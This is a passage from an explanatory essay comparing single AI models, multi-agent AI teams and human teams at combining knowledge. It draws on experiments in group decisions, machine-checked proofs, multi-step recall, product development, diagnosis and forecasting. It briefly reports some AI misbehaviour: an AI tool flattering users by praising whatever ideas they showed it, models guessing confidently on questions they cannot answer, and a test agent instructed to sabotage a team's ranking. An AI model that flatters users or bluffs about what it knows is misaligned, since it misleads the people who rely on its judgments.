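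The two arrangements also made different mistakes. On 1,175 of the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right both alone and in a sequential team on 265, right only alone on 124, and right only in the team on 72. The single agent stayed closer to the question, while the team considered about twice as many people, places and things and sometimes drifted off topic. Choosing the right answer whenever either arrangement found it would have scored 39 percent, compared with 33 percent for the single agent. But a second attempt by the single agent might also have answered more questions correctly.

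Tran and Kiela predicted that teams would win when a single agent can't make good use of its context, for example because it is long or confusing. They tested this by damaging the text they gave to a small Alibaba model. The sequential team did better when they masked 70 percent of the tokens or replaced them with random ones. The single agent kept a slight lead when they deleted 70 percent, and it stayed ahead throughout when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics. Irrelevant material is far more common at work than scrambled text, although a few extra sentences are a mild test of it.

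Newer models show a similar pattern on larger jobs. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model on building 50 web applications. Each team's lead agent could give parts of the job to up to five others at a time. Using a team multiplied the cost by between 1.8 and 5.1, and the improvement was statistically significant in just one of the four comparisons. In that case, a team running OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol at medium effort passed 84.9 percent of the tests, compared with 77.6 percent for one agent. A single agent at maximum effort passed 89 percent but cost more than the medium-effort team and took three times as long.

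### When the team knows who the expert is

Copies of one model have no expert among them, so Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, created one by giving one agent in a team of four an expert's reasoning about a survival problem. The team had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht, and the researchers scored the team by how far its ranking was from the expert's.

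Even when the researchers told the teams who the expert was, the teams' error was 82 percent higher than that of the expert working alone on the moon problem and 59 percent higher on the yacht problem. The figures were almost the same when the teams weren't told. According to Pappu and colleagues, groups of people usually match their expert once they know who it is.

The conversations suggest why the AI teams did not. In one, the expert objected to ranking a portable heater high, because the crew was on the sunlit side of the moon and their suits controlled the temperature. Another agent then proposed a compromise and put the heater eighth. On the moon problem and a version of the student-president task, teams did worse the more often members proposed a middle position, and better the more often they deferred to the expert. Compromise may also have protected the teams from bad advice, since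 an agent instructed to sabotage the ranking did little harm. The agents in these tests ran on two small, older models, so stronger models may behave differently.

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different, mostly stronger models on 100 questions from each of five sets. Their best-known result is a loss of 6.3 to 41.1 percent. According to the abstract, this was the loss when the team knew who the expert was, but the detailed results show that it applies to teams that did not know.

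| Question set | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The researchers measured the loss against the last column, a harsh standard because it includes lucky guesses. If four agents guess independently on a question with four options, at least one will be right 68 percent of the time, but the team will have no reason to believe that agent. When the expert was named, the loss was between 3.7 and 24.2 percent, and the teams beat the best single model on four of the five sets.

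That success depended on a very good directory. The researchers chose each question's expert from the models that did best on it, so naming the expert gave the team a strong hint about whose answer to use. Teams without the hint did about as well as their best member on four sets and ten points worse on MATH-500. The results support a smaller claim than the title suggests. These teams gained little from discussion when they had to find the expert themselves, and they did not make full use of the expert even when they were told who it was.

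### Work that exceeds one context

Many jobs are too large for any model's context window, unlike a hidden-profile task, which fits on a page. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. Dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They took 11 days, wrote 13 million lines and proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems.

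The agents produced about six billion tokens. A million-token context would hold one six-thousandth of that, and a single agent writing 100 tokens per second would need almost two years to produce it. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, considers the proof too large and interconnected for any single agent. An agent that saved notes and restarted repeatedly might eventually finish, but not in 11 days at that speed.

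Another team completed an even larger project in October. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to check the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long, and the Lean version has 43.1 million lines.

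Agents can also divide up a search. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects and discuss their work on a shared forum. They found 266 flaws. Agents working separately found 21, using about a quarter as many tokens. About half of the 266 were in parts of the code that the separate agents weren't told to search. In the parts that both groups searched, the two methods found flaws at similar rates per token. Running many agents clearly helped, but the benefit of letting them talk is less clear.

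### What the proof checker contributed

Lean helped these teams catch errors, in part as a chart helps a ship's navigators, who can tell that a bearing is wrong when the lines they plot form a large triangle. If Lean accepts a proof, any agent can build on it without understanding it or deciding whether to trust the agent that wrote it. The team doesn't have to identify the expert, and there is no middle position between a valid proof and an invalid one.

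The checker doesn't test whether a statement is the one people want proved, so a flawless proof of the wrong theorem would pass. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the final statement matched the one in Lean's public library of mathematics. If the final statement is correct, a badly chosen intermediate statement can waste effort but can't make the theorem false. The agents still had reason to check one another's statements, and a technical note from Anthropic reports that they did.

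Even with the checker, Anthropic's early attempts failed because agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The team succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Agents could see from the graph which statements were ready to prove, and could search descriptions in ordinary language for results that others had finished. The graph also showed each missing piece as an unproved statement, whereas in a hidden profile nobody knows which facts are missing.

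*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later run without Prove2Me. One lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, using a third as many tokens. They recorded tasks and notes in an ordinary shared database and kept their files in a common store, where a grader checked each proof. They had much less to plan because they started with 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first run. The result suggests that better models can work with a less specialized shared record but still need one.

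In both projects, mathematicians had already discovered how the fields fit together. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the blog of a group that had been formalizing the theorem itself, identifies the route as one that three mathematicians set out in 1995. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they gave their agents an initial blueprint. The agents in the classification project also exposed a problem in a published argument and found a way around it. But in both projects much of the integration was done before the agents started, as it was for the pilots with their printed speed cards.

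Anthropic gave teams of up to 80 agents 12 hours and a shared forum to build a computer game, without such a plan or checker. Their games ran at the wrong speed and had baffling controls, whether the agents organized themselves, had set roles or took orders from a chief executive. A computer can check whether code runs, but the agents had no comparable test of whether a person would enjoy the game.

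### Conversations inside one model

A single agent may also work somewhat like a team. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 often write a dialogue while they work on a problem, in which one voice proposes an answer, another objects and the two settle their differences. When the researchers rewarded models only for correct answers, the models began to do this more, which suggests that it helps.

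In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans and colleagues (2026) cite this work to support a broader claim that intelligence is social throughout and that the next great advance will come from many interacting minds rather than one enormous one. The dialogues are evidence that disagreement improves reasoning, but not that the voices should belong to separate agents. All the voices in one model's reasoning draw on the same context, so an internal debate can provide a second opinion without creating a hidden profile, in which one voice has facts that the others lack.

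### From copies to colleagues

Copies of one model working as a group fail to use much of the information they hold between them, even though they don't get tired or worry about their reputations, and they keep their notes during the discussion. Fatigue, concern for reputation and reliance on memory therefore can't be the only reasons that human groups fail at hidden profiles. But language models learn from human writing and may have picked up our habit of agreeing too soon, so their failures are not fully independent evidence about what causes ours.

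The size of the loss is even harder to apply to human teams. Copies of a model have the same training, so any of them can understand a fact that another mentions. A software developer who hears about a worn fan may not see why it matters, which would make the loss larger for human teams. But experienced colleagues might lose less, because they know whom to ask and whom to believe after years of working together, while most of the agents in these tests had not worked together before.

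People also differ from one another in ways that copies of a model don't. When 30 agents began building a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name. Four people with different training are more likely than four copies to catch an error in a calculation, because the copies may all make the same mistake. Tests with copies probably underestimate this benefit of a human team.

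Colleagues may also want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of users who shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Preventing agents from ordering food until they had read their messages fixed more of the failed orders than trying again did. A hospital's departments also compete for money and staff, and an experiment in which every agent has the same goal doesn't measure the harm from that competition.

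## Does a single broad AI system integrate knowledge better than a team?

Specialists in different fields may each hold half of an answer without knowing that the other half exists.

People with Raynaud's syndrome have fingers that turn white and numb in the cold because the small arteries supplying them tighten too much. In 1986, after reading other people's research, the information scientist Don Swanson suggested that fish oil might help. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that one body of research connected Raynaud's with thicker blood and platelets that clump more readily, while another connected fish oil with thinner blood and less clumping. Nobody had directly connected the two literatures before Swanson.

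Even a perfect directory of who knows what would not have led a rheumatologist to this idea, because it would have shown which colleague to ask about fish oil but given no reason to ask. The engineers with the failing online service have only three sets of records to compare, while the rheumatologist would have had to consider every substance that anyone had studied.

### From noticing to combining

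To derive a treatment from two literatures, somebody has to notice that another field matters, find the relevant knowledge, convey it, judge whether it is reliable and combine it with what they already know.

| Step | In the fish-oil case | What a team needs | What a broad model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Suspecting that research on diet bears on cold fingers | A member with a reason to look outside the field | A question or search that brings up both subjects |
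| Finding | Locating the studies of fish oil and blood | A current directory or a good index | Facts it learned reliably, or a search tool |
| Conveying | Explaining what fish oil does to platelets | A willing colleague and terms that both people understand | Both facts in its context |
| Judging | Deciding whether the studies are sound | Knowledge of whom to trust | Knowledge of its own limits |
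| Combining | Inferring that fish oil might help | Somebody who understands both halves | Reasoning that uses both halves |

The model's clearest advantage is in noticing connections between topics, because there are so many pairs to check. Suppose medical research has 1,000 topics, with one specialist in each. If each of the 499,500 pairs of specialists met for an hour, every specialist would spend about half a working year in meetings. A company could use copies of a model to consider all the pairs far sooner. But someone has to request that search, and a doctor who asks a model only about Raynaud's hasn't requested it.

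Conveying knowledge is also easier within one model than across a team. Members of a varied team may lack a shared vocabulary, or may choose not to answer a stranger's question. A model trained on the literature of both fields can use both sets of terms, and it doesn't depend on one person's willingness to answer another.

Judging the links is harder, because a search of every pair also produces many false leads. Suppose 500 of the pairs contain a useful link, and a model flags 80 percent of those along with 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 400 useful links and 4,990 useless ones, so only about 7 percent of its suggestions would be worth pursuing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends that such searches use claims and evidence, not just words that occur together. That should reduce the false leads, but experiments are still needed to show which of the remaining links are real.

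*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) shows how much work it takes to check one link. The researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules of fish oil or olive oil a day, then cooled their fingers in water baths and timed how long it took for an attack to begin. After six weeks of fish oil, the median time had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack at a later visit in 5 of 11 who took fish oil and 1 of 9 who took olive oil. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because by an exact test on those counts, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in favour of fish oil about 12 percent of the time.

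Fish oil did not help patients whose Raynaud's came with another disease. Neither a team nor a model could have inferred that just by combining the two bodies of research Swanson connected.

### Do models join the facts they know?

A single model may know several facts without being able to combine them. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ImplicitHop* with questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", which requires one fact about the film and another about the director. They turned off the models' written reasoning, so each model had to answer at once, and they used only questions for which the model had already given each fact correctly when asked separately.

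Three leading open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, joined two facts from memory only 37 to 64 percent of the time. With four or more facts, they succeeded at most 12 percent of the time. When the prompt stated the facts, the same models joined two facts every time and three at least 94 percent of the time, even though the prompt used invented names in place of the real ones and included 16 irrelevant chains of facts.

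Models can still fail to combine facts when the prompt contains them. When the prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, the three models nearly always named a direct neighbour of a given point correctly, but they named a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained language models on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The models could recall each fact, but they did no better than chance when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately. They did much better when they could first write down the intermediate step. They also succeeded without writing down that step when both facts had appeared in the same training document or the same prompt, and often when one fact came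 from their original training.

This matters for cases like Swanson's, because when two literatures don't cite each other, one document rarely contains both halves of an answer. But a model learns real medical facts during its original training, so joining them should be easier than joining two invented facts.

A language model can have learned both facts needed to answer the question about Russ and still fail. It processes text through a stack of layers, one after another, so it has to identify Hay in the lower layers and then look up Hay's birthplace in the upper ones. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on symbolic facts and examined its layers. The lower layers found the linking item correctly. But for facts that the model had only seen on their own, the upper layers had learned to output an answer that the lower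 layers had already found, and could not use the linking item to look up another fact.

When Zhang and colleagues sent the intermediate result through the same layers a second time, the model could also join these facts. This design, called a looped transformer, may not be enough by itself. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a standard and a looped transformer to predict every word, as developers train ordinary language models. Both answered almost none of the two-step questions whose linking item had never appeared in a two-step example.

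Larger models are better at joining two facts without writing out the steps, but in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only the largest models trained from scratch began to do it. These models had eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and had trained on a trillion tokens. Even their advantage over guessing mostly disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

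The newest commercial models are far ahead of these. Rohan Subramani (2026) ran 24 prompts at least 20 times each on two OpenAI models with written reasoning turned off. For one question, the model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. GPT-6 Astra was right every time, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30 percent of the time. When the question replaced Belgrade's name with a clue about a river that flows past Einstein's birthplace, Astra's score fell to 20 percent and Sol's to zero. Subramani estimates that Astra can combine about four or five facts without written reasoning, and Sol two or three. The test was informal, but the difference between the models is too large to dismiss.

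In ordinary use, models can write out their reasoning, which removes much of the difficulty when the question specifies what to look up. To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", a model can find the spouse and then the city. A question about treatments for Raynaud's doesn't point to fish oil in this way. Until something brings the fish-oil research into the model's context, it is a little like a fact that a colleague never mentions. The single agents in HiddenBench had every fact in the prompt, so their high scores don't show how often a model would retrieve the right facts by itself.

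### A geometry problem and number theory

At least one AI model has connected distant fields at the frontier of research. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with points one unit apart, each inner point has four such partners. If the spacing is one fifth of a unit, it has 12. Some are five steps away along a row or column, and the others are three steps along one and four along the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Numbers that are the sum of two squares in many ways therefore give grids with many such partners. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than these grids.

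In 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model replaced the numbers behind the grid with more complicated systems from algebraic number theory, whose richer symmetries create many more pairs one unit apart. Lean's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* splits the proof into an arithmetic part, which constructs the number system, and a geometric part. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Will Sawin puts the gain at about one percent more pairs each time the number of points doubles. Erdős had expected almost no such gain to be possible.

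This is good evidence that a single model can use one field to solve a problem in another where specialists had made no such progress for eighty years. It is weaker evidence that the model succeeded because of its breadth. Erdős's own grids already used number theory, and the idea of trying larger number systems was not entirely new. But most experts probably believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to spend months looking for a counterexample. Pursuing an approach that looked unpromising may have mattered as much as knowledge of both fields. A single success also gives little indication of how often such attempts fail.

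Ideas are also unusually easy to judge in mathematics. Anyone with the right software can check a proof, whereas testing Swanson's idea required patients to take capsules for months.

### Guessing

A team member who doesn't know an answer can say so and suggest a colleague who might. This takes metamemory, the knowledge of what one does and doesn't know. Metamemory matters even more in a broad model than in a specialist, because people often ask the model about fields in which they can't check its answers.

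The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess instead of declining to answer. In its November 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. In the October results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4 percent of such questions.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The first guesses on 59 percent of the other 40 and gives about 24 wrong answers, so 28 percent of its answers are wrong. The second guesses on 4 percent of those 40, and fewer than 3 percent of its answers are wrong. These errors accumulate when a conclusion needs answers from several fields. With one answer from each of three fields, and independent errors, all three will be right about 37 percent of the time with the first model and 92 percent with the second.

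A low guessing rate is useful only if the model also gives many correct answers, since a model that declined every question would never guess. Still, the large difference between the two models suggests that a broad model doesn't have to guess often. People also have trouble judging their own knowledge, as the Dutch board members did when they chose among candidates.

### People with tools

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that human abilities come more from our mastery of tools than from our biology. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections. Computers have a decisive advantage in chess because they can do enormous amounts of calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting involves much less calculation, so a trained team with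 simple tools can already be nearly as accurate as possible.

The writer Scott Alexander objects that evolution never selected our ancestors for accurate forecasts, so we have no reason to think people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the relevant limit is not biological, since better polls and training improve forecasts without changing the brain.

In their view, a fair comparison would set a broad model against five experts who can use their databases, search engines and institutions, rather than experts who answer from memory. Swanson's discovery supports this, because he found the link in 1986 without anything like a modern AI system.

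The argument becomes less clear when one of the team's tools is a broad model. If the model suggests fish oil and the rheumatologist designs the trial, the team succeeds, but the model has integrated the knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that advances in AI can improve both AI alone and people who use AI. That makes it harder for AI alone to outperform those people, but they may still gain a lot from the model's breadth.

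Specialists also know things that nobody has written down. A technician may recognize the sound of a fan that is about to fail, and a rheumatologist may have a good idea which patients will keep taking 12 capsules a day. A model trained on text can't learn such things until somebody records them or lets it observe the work.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan adds that people who work in a field know much more than AI researchers about what AI can and can't do there. He points out that radiologists still have work, though apparently not because of anything they are known to do better than AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. This is a reason to doubt that AI will quickly replace whole professions, but it is weak evidence that radiologists' unwritten knowledge protects their jobs. Hospitals may keep them for legal reasons or because patients want a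 doctor to be responsible.

### One system that can be copied

In his essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel imagines companies staffed by AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. Such a company could copy its best engineer, including all their skills and unwritten knowledge. It could also copy a whole team that works well together, which a hospital can't do with a surgeon and a familiar scrub nurse. It would lose nothing when a worker left, whereas a human team's directory of who knows what goes out of date.

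Patel also expects a central AI to absorb what all its copies learn. A human chief executive must rely on filtered reports, but the copies could exchange their internal representations directly, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Patel is only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

Copies of today's models communicate through text, and in hidden-profile tests they often failed to share decisive facts, so identical workers don't necessarily communicate well. Copying also spreads mistakes. If a model has learned something false about platelets, a thousand copies will probably agree on it, much as two pilots can read the same wrong speeds from one card. A company can copy unwritten knowledge only after at least one of its systems has acquired it.

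AISafety.info argues that a large group would be unable to solve some problems, regardless of its members' combined knowledge. For example, it says ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, because Einstein was thinking at a higher level, an advantage Bostrom calls quality. A reader of the essay replied that ordinary minds might reach the same level if they were organized cleverly enough.

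Nobody can run this experiment, and Einstein didn't work entirely alone. He needed a kind of geometry he hadn't mastered, and his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, directed him to it. Einstein knew what he was missing and whom to ask, so he only needed a directory of who knew what. The example supports the value of a mind that can see the problem, but it doesn't show that the same mind must hold all the relevant knowledge.

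Broad factual knowledge may be the easiest advantage to give an AI system. Patel points out that even Llama-7B, a small model by current standards, contains more knowledge of both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert has. He expects complex skills and unwritten knowledge to take up much more of a model's capacity, so the AI workers in his imagined firm would still specialize. A plumbing model would interpret a physics model's answer better than most plumbers would interpret a physicist's, but it would still have to recognize that its problem involved physics.

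## Measured comparisons of AI systems, teams, and teams with AI

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a broad AI system would do better than its tumour board, the surgeon, radiologist, pathologist and oncologist who meet every week to plan cancer treatment. It could give both the same cases and compare their plans. The hospital should use its real board, because four specialists who had just met would not know who knows what or have routines for working together. The board should also have the scans, records and reference works it normally uses. Both sides need the same information and time, and the cases must require more than one specialty, because if a good radiologist could settle every case alone, the test would only compare the system with a radiologist.

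Three recent comparisons each meet some of these conditions.

| Comparison | Human side | AI side | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products at Procter & Gamble | Single employees, and pairs who mostly didn't know each other | Single employees and pairs, each with an AI tool | An established team, and AI working alone |
| Microsoft's study of diagnosis | Single general physicians with reference materials | An AI system alone | A team, specialists, and physicians with AI |
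| Metaculus's forecasting comparison | Pooled forecasts of ten professionals | Pooled forecasts of ten AI systems | A team reasoning together, and forecasters with AI |

### Product developers with and without AI

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The journal version covers 791 employees, whom the researchers randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, and with or without an AI tool. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. The tool was built on OpenAI's GPT-4, or on GPT-4o in the July 2024 workshop.

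All participants spent a day developing an idea for a real problem in their own business unit. Experts who didn't know which group a proposal came from then scored its quality from 1 to 10.

| | Proposals | Average quality, in standard deviations | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 (baseline) | 5.8% |
| Pair | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
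| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

AI helped a single employee about as much as a colleague from the other side of the company did. Individuals with AI scored slightly higher than pairs without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The gains were modest. If scores follow a bell curve, a proposal from one person with AI would beat one from a person without it about 60 percent of the time.

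Adding a human colleague to an employee who already had AI hardly changed the average quality of proposals. It may have produced more outstanding ones, since pairs with AI reached the top tenth about twice as often as individuals with AI. That difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the evidence for a difference between pairs with and without AI is weaker still.

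AI improved the work of individuals by 0.37 standard deviations and the work of pairs by 0.15. The researchers estimate from this difference that about 60 percent of the benefit to individuals came from replacing what a human partner would have provided. They call the estimate indicative, and it is very uncertain because the improvement for pairs was not statistically significant.

The pairs are a poor stand-in for an established team. Most partners didn't know each other, and they worked together by video for a single day. The radio builders and surgical teams described earlier did better with colleagues they knew, so experienced partners might have gained more than 0.24 from working together. The test of AI was weak too, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and the employees had little practice using them. The experiment therefore probably understates what both good teams and current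 AI systems can do.

### Technical and commercial proposals

The evaluators also rated how technical each proposal was. Among people who worked alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose marketing ones. With AI, both groups proposed a similar mix of the two.

Pairs without AI had both technical and commercial expertise, but their proposals still tended to cluster at the technical or the commercial end. The researchers think the more influential partner's view probably prevailed. With AI, the pairs' proposals clustered in the middle. This is thin evidence that teams fail to integrate what their members know until an AI tool helps. The researchers' statistic for detecting two clusters was 0.564 for pairs without AI, barely above the 0.556 for a completely flat distribution.

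Quality scores did not vary significantly with how technical a proposal was, so a balanced proposal was not necessarily a better one. The results show that AI helped people work outside their own specialty, but not that combining the two specialties made the products better.

Compared with a teammate, AI seems to have been most useful to people who lacked experience. Among employees who rarely develop products, working in a pair improved quality by 0.02 standard deviations, while working alone with AI improved it by 0.32. Among employees who do this work regularly, the figures were 0.31 and 0.43. The groups are small, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the pattern makes sense because two people who are both new to a task can't get much help from each other.

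Everyone wrote five short ideas and chose one to develop, and people without AI were better at choosing. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 percent for people with AI and 20 percent for a random choice. The researchers suggest that people with AI may have chosen less well because the AI praised whatever they showed it, or because they understood ideas less well when they had not thought of them themselves. People with AI still developed better ideas on average, because all five of their ideas tended to be better.

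Length is unlikely to explain the whole gain from AI. The proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, which might have impressed the evaluators, but longer proposals did not score higher among people without AI, and AI also improved the five short ideas.

### Diagnosing difficult cases

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses simulated patients. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the simulation from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A physician or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file acts as a gatekeeper and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the file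 doesn't include a requested test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was unimportant.

This tests integration better than an exam question that lists all the relevant facts. In one case, a newborn had low blood sugar because of a teratoma, a kind of tumour. Solving it requires connecting the low blood sugar to a tumour, though different specialists usually handle the two.

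MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83 percent of the difficult cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36 percent with access to textbooks and online references and in 22 percent without it. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

Physicians gained 14 points from reference materials, which shows why a fair test has to let people use their normal tools. A general physician with a baffling patient can normally consult other doctors too. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes the participants as general physicians, and each worked alone. The study is strong evidence that the system beats one generalist at this task, but it did not measure how well a cardiologist, a radiologist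 and an endocrinologist would do together.

The individual scores don't allow a good estimate of a team's score either. If five physicians each had an independent 36 percent chance of solving a case, at least one of them would solve it 89 percent of the time, which is higher than the system's score. This figure is far too optimistic for a team, because most physicians fail on the same hard cases, and the team would still have to recognize the right answer. Its true score could lie almost anywhere between 36 and 89 percent, or even below 36 if the members talked one another out of correct answers.

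MAI-DxO is organized a little like a team. In the 2025 version, one language model plays five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third looks for evidence against the favourite diagnosis, a fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks the work for mistakes. The roles divide up the reasoning rather than medical specialties such as cardiology or radiology, and every role can draw on everything the model knows.

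Nori and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3 model without the panel. It was right in 78.6 percent of cases and ordered tests costing an average of $7,850. With the panel, it was right in 79.9 percent at a cost of $2,397, or in 85.5 percent at $7,184 when they set up the system for maximum accuracy. The panel also raised the accuracy of other companies' models, by an average of 11 percentage points. o3 alone had most of the system's accuracy advantage over the physicians, and adding the panel to it mainly reduced the cost of tests.

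Physicians and the AI system received the same information, but only as text. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), a report on a different study, notes that clinicians also rely on images, sounds and nonverbal cues. A text simulation leaves out cues such as how a patient breathes or hesitates before answering. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that in that different study, an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67 percent of emergency cases, and physicians in 55 percent. This 12-point lead is much smaller than Microsoft's 33-point lead. The two studies used different cases, systems and ways of scoring, so neither number is a good estimate of how far ahead AI would be in a particular hospital.

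### Ten forecasters and ten bots

The human side is much stronger in forecasting comparisons. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting bots on the platform Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that the professionals had led by 20 points.

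On Metaculus's usual logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead means giving about 22 percent more probability to what happened, for example 61 percent instead of 50. A 0.26-point lead is the difference between 50.1 and 50 percent. The bots closed nearly all of the gap in about a year, and nothing in the trend suggests that they will stop there, so the tie is weak support for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting.

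Metaculus calls each side a team, but it scores each side's pooled forecasts, which combine ten separate probabilities into one. Pooling works well when forecasters make different random errors, because estimates that are too high offset estimates that are too low. But it can't replace a conversation in which people put facts together.

Suppose two people forecast whether a bridge will open by June. One knows that the builder's main crane has broken, but assumes that a spare is available. The other knows that the spare is in another country, but assumes that the main crane works. Each gives the bridge a 75 percent chance, so the average of their forecasts is also 75 percent. If they talked, they would realize that the builder has no crane available and put the chance close to zero. Averaging their forecasts could not produce that answer, because an average always lies between the numbers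 that go into it.

The result shows that a group of bots can match a group of excellent forecasters when neither group needs to reason together. It does not show whether ten forecasters who discussed each question at length would do better than their pooled forecast, or whether they would overlook facts that only one of them knew, as other groups do.

### An AI system as a member of the team

In most of these comparisons, AI competes with the team. A team can also include an AI system in its directory and ask it about whatever the members don't know. The tumour board might ask its pathologist about a tissue sample and the AI system about a rare drug interaction. If this worked perfectly, the team would have the AI system's breadth of knowledge as well as everything its members had learned from experience.

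Bienefeld and colleagues studied intensive-care teams that could consult an AI diagnostic system. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, report that these teams suggested more new hypotheses and spoke up more often when they used the system as a source of knowledge, but only if they were already among the better teams. Bienefeld and colleagues attribute this partly to whether members understood how the system produced its knowledge and could judge how far to trust it. If the pattern holds elsewhere, AI will help most in teams that already share knowledge well, and less in those that lose the most by sharing it poorly. But good teams may also differ from poor ones in workload or training, so the finding doesn't prove that better teamwork makes the AI useful.

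To use an AI system as a colleague, people have to learn what it knows. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people who regularly use AI at work. They had a good sense of which tasks suited it, such as editing text or fixing code, and trusted it most when they had supplied the content. They were much more doubtful about facts the AI supplied. One complained that it "always acts as if it knows everything, even when it doesn't".

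The participants learned about the AI systems, but the systems recognized the participants' expertise only temporarily, so they could not build up a directory of who knew what. A colleague who hears that a server is running hot may volunteer that this could explain the time-outs. The systems in these interviews instead relied on the user to see that a question was worth asking, which loses much of the benefit of their broad knowledge.

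Newer tools may reduce this problem. Some AI systems now keep notes from earlier work, and *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) proposes letting colleagues' AI agents exchange such notes, but it reports no measured benefit yet. A team would still have to keep its own directory current, because an AI model, unlike a pathologist's knowledge, can change overnight. A company can replace it with one that has different strengths and guesses more or less often when it lacks the answer.

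### Where trust goes wrong

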